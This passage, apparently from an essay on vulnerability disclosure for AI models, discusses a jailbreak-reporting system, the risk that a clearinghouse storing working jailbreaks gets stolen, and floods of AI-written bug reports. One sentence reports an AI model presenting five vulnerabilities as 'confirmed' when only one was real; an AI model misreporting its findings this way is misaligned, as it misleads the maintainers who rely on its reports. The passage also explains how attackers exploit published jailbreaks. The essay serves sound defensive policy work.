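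That pressure is strongest on companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those companies are already the most likely to answer reports. For the rest, Barton-Cooper and Gleave hope that liability and regulation will help, but they also suggest that fear of liability is one reason companies stay silent. A law requiring developers to acknowledge serious reports would be more dependable.

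### A store of working jailbreaks

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues recognise that a system collecting unfixed flaws is an obvious target for thieves, so their design avoids keeping a central store. By default, a finder creates the report on her own computer, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The design also limits what each recipient sees, so a public incident database would get less technical detail than the developer.

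This is a good answer for a finder who downloads her report and sends it herself, but it's less complete for automatic delivery. The paper's technical appendix describes letting recipients retrieve past reports, filter them and export them in bulk, which would require storing the reports somewhere. Each recipient also keeps its own copy. If a jailbreak goes to ten organisations, the least careful of them could leak it, so the finder should send the working prompt to the affected developers and a coordinator, and a general description to everyone else.

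The clearinghouse would be a more attractive target because it would need working jailbreaks to grade them, and might also host collections of them for training classifiers. Security organisations have long accepted a similar risk. CERT/CC receives details of unpatched software flaws, and 0DIN has a catalogue of well over 100 jailbreaks. But the risk lasts longer with jailbreaks, because an attacker may be able to adapt one that a developer has blocked.

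A theft could therefore do serious harm, but the present arrangement is also risky because finders who can't reach a company sometimes post their methods on X, where anyone can read them. A clearinghouse could reduce the harm from a theft by deleting working prompts once developers had them and storing biology material separately.

### The flood of machine-generated reports

Software maintainers have struggled with reports written by AI. Willison quotes a developer on the Linux kernel's security list, who said that the list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026, roughly a twentyfold increase. The extra reports were mostly rubbish during 2025, but by April 2026 most were correct. The list had to recruit more maintainers, and it now received duplicate reports from different people every day.

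The curl project went through a similar change. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how curl stopped paying bounties and briefly left HackerOne, then returned without the payments. Stenberg wrote in April that junk reports were no longer a problem. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities was higher than before the AI boom, but there were so many good reports that he expected maintainers to struggle more than they had.

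Bad reports are still a problem elsewhere. At Apple, machine-generated submissions obscured a serious one, according to Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a surge of AI reports, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. Even a strong model can present false findings as certain. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl's code, but human reviewers found that only one was real, and it was of low severity.

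FLARE-AI could make this worse, because reporting takes less work and each report can go to more recipients. If someone sends a worthless report to 12 organisations, 12 teams may have to read it. Security researchers warned the designers that people could also flood the system with slightly different versions of the same prompt, and suggested using software that recognises reports with similar meanings.

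A clearinghouse's staff could check each report once and send only the valid ones to developers, as CERT/CC's review already does in part. But a coordinator with a small staff could become a bottleneck for the whole industry.

Some model flaws may be easier to check automatically than software bugs. A developer can use a script to test a reported jailbreak on the same model version with the same safeguards. At Fable 5's launch prices, 50 attempts with fairly short prompts and answers would cost about $3. An expert still has to judge whether a biology answer is accurate enough to be dangerous, but the script would save them from reading about jailbreaks that don't work.

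### Does AI make outside reports less valuable?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, thinks maintainers no longer owe outside reports special treatment. Under the traditional bargain he describes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), a finder gave maintainers a rare insight and kept it secret while they prepared a fix. In return, they answered quickly and credited her.

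He argues that AI has made both the finder's insight and her secrecy less valuable. Language models are "as good as almost any security researcher", and maintainers can run them too, so the insight is no longer rare. Attackers can also run them, so keeping a report secret protects users less. The scarce resource is now the time needed to work out which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much because the maintainers have no reason to trust her judgement. He would rather maintainers spent their time on checking, rapid repair and prevention.

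Other maintainers had been thinking similarly. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Jacob, 2026) quotes a message in which Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to assume that others could easily find any flaw a researcher had found using a language model.

Valsorda agrees that maintainers should still give special treatment to reports of extremely severe vulnerabilities and to reports from people they trust. Avery Pennarun replied that the situation may be temporary, because once tools catch most bugs before release, the remaining ones will once again be hard to find. Valsorda wasn't sure, and described his post as an observation about the present rather than a long-term prediction. OpenAI still sees a use for coordination. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, its five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds in other people's software lets the maintainers decide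 who learns about them first.

The argument applies well to conventional bugs in AI products, because an attacker could use AI to search for them much as Alt Security's team did.

The case for relying on a developer's own search is weaker for jailbreaks. OpenAI searched for them automatically before releasing GPT-5.6, yet the UK AI Security Institute's testers also found universal jailbreaks in every round of their own testing. Ordinary finders without the testers' access might do less well, but a developer's own search evidently doesn't make outside testing redundant.

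Secrecy also remains more useful for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. To find a jailbreak in a commercial model, an attacker has to send his attempts to the developer, which may block them or close his account. If a jailbreak has been published, he can skip this trial and error. A software project may be able to release a patch within days, but a developer may need much longer to retrain a classifier, so users depend on the embargo for longer.

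These differences shrink when the jailbreak is simple, because an attacker who can build it by combining public techniques doesn't need to wait for a report. The differences also largely disappear for models with downloadable weights, which attackers can test privately for as long as they like.

Valsorda's argument applies least to harmful behaviour that involves no attacker. An AI tool can send a chatbot thousands of invented medical questions, but these tests may not reveal that the advice is useless in a particular clinic, or that the chatbot misinterprets the words patients there use to describe a symptom. A nurse who works there would know, and her report would offer the kind of insight that Valsorda says has become common in software, but many existing programmes would reject it as out of scope.
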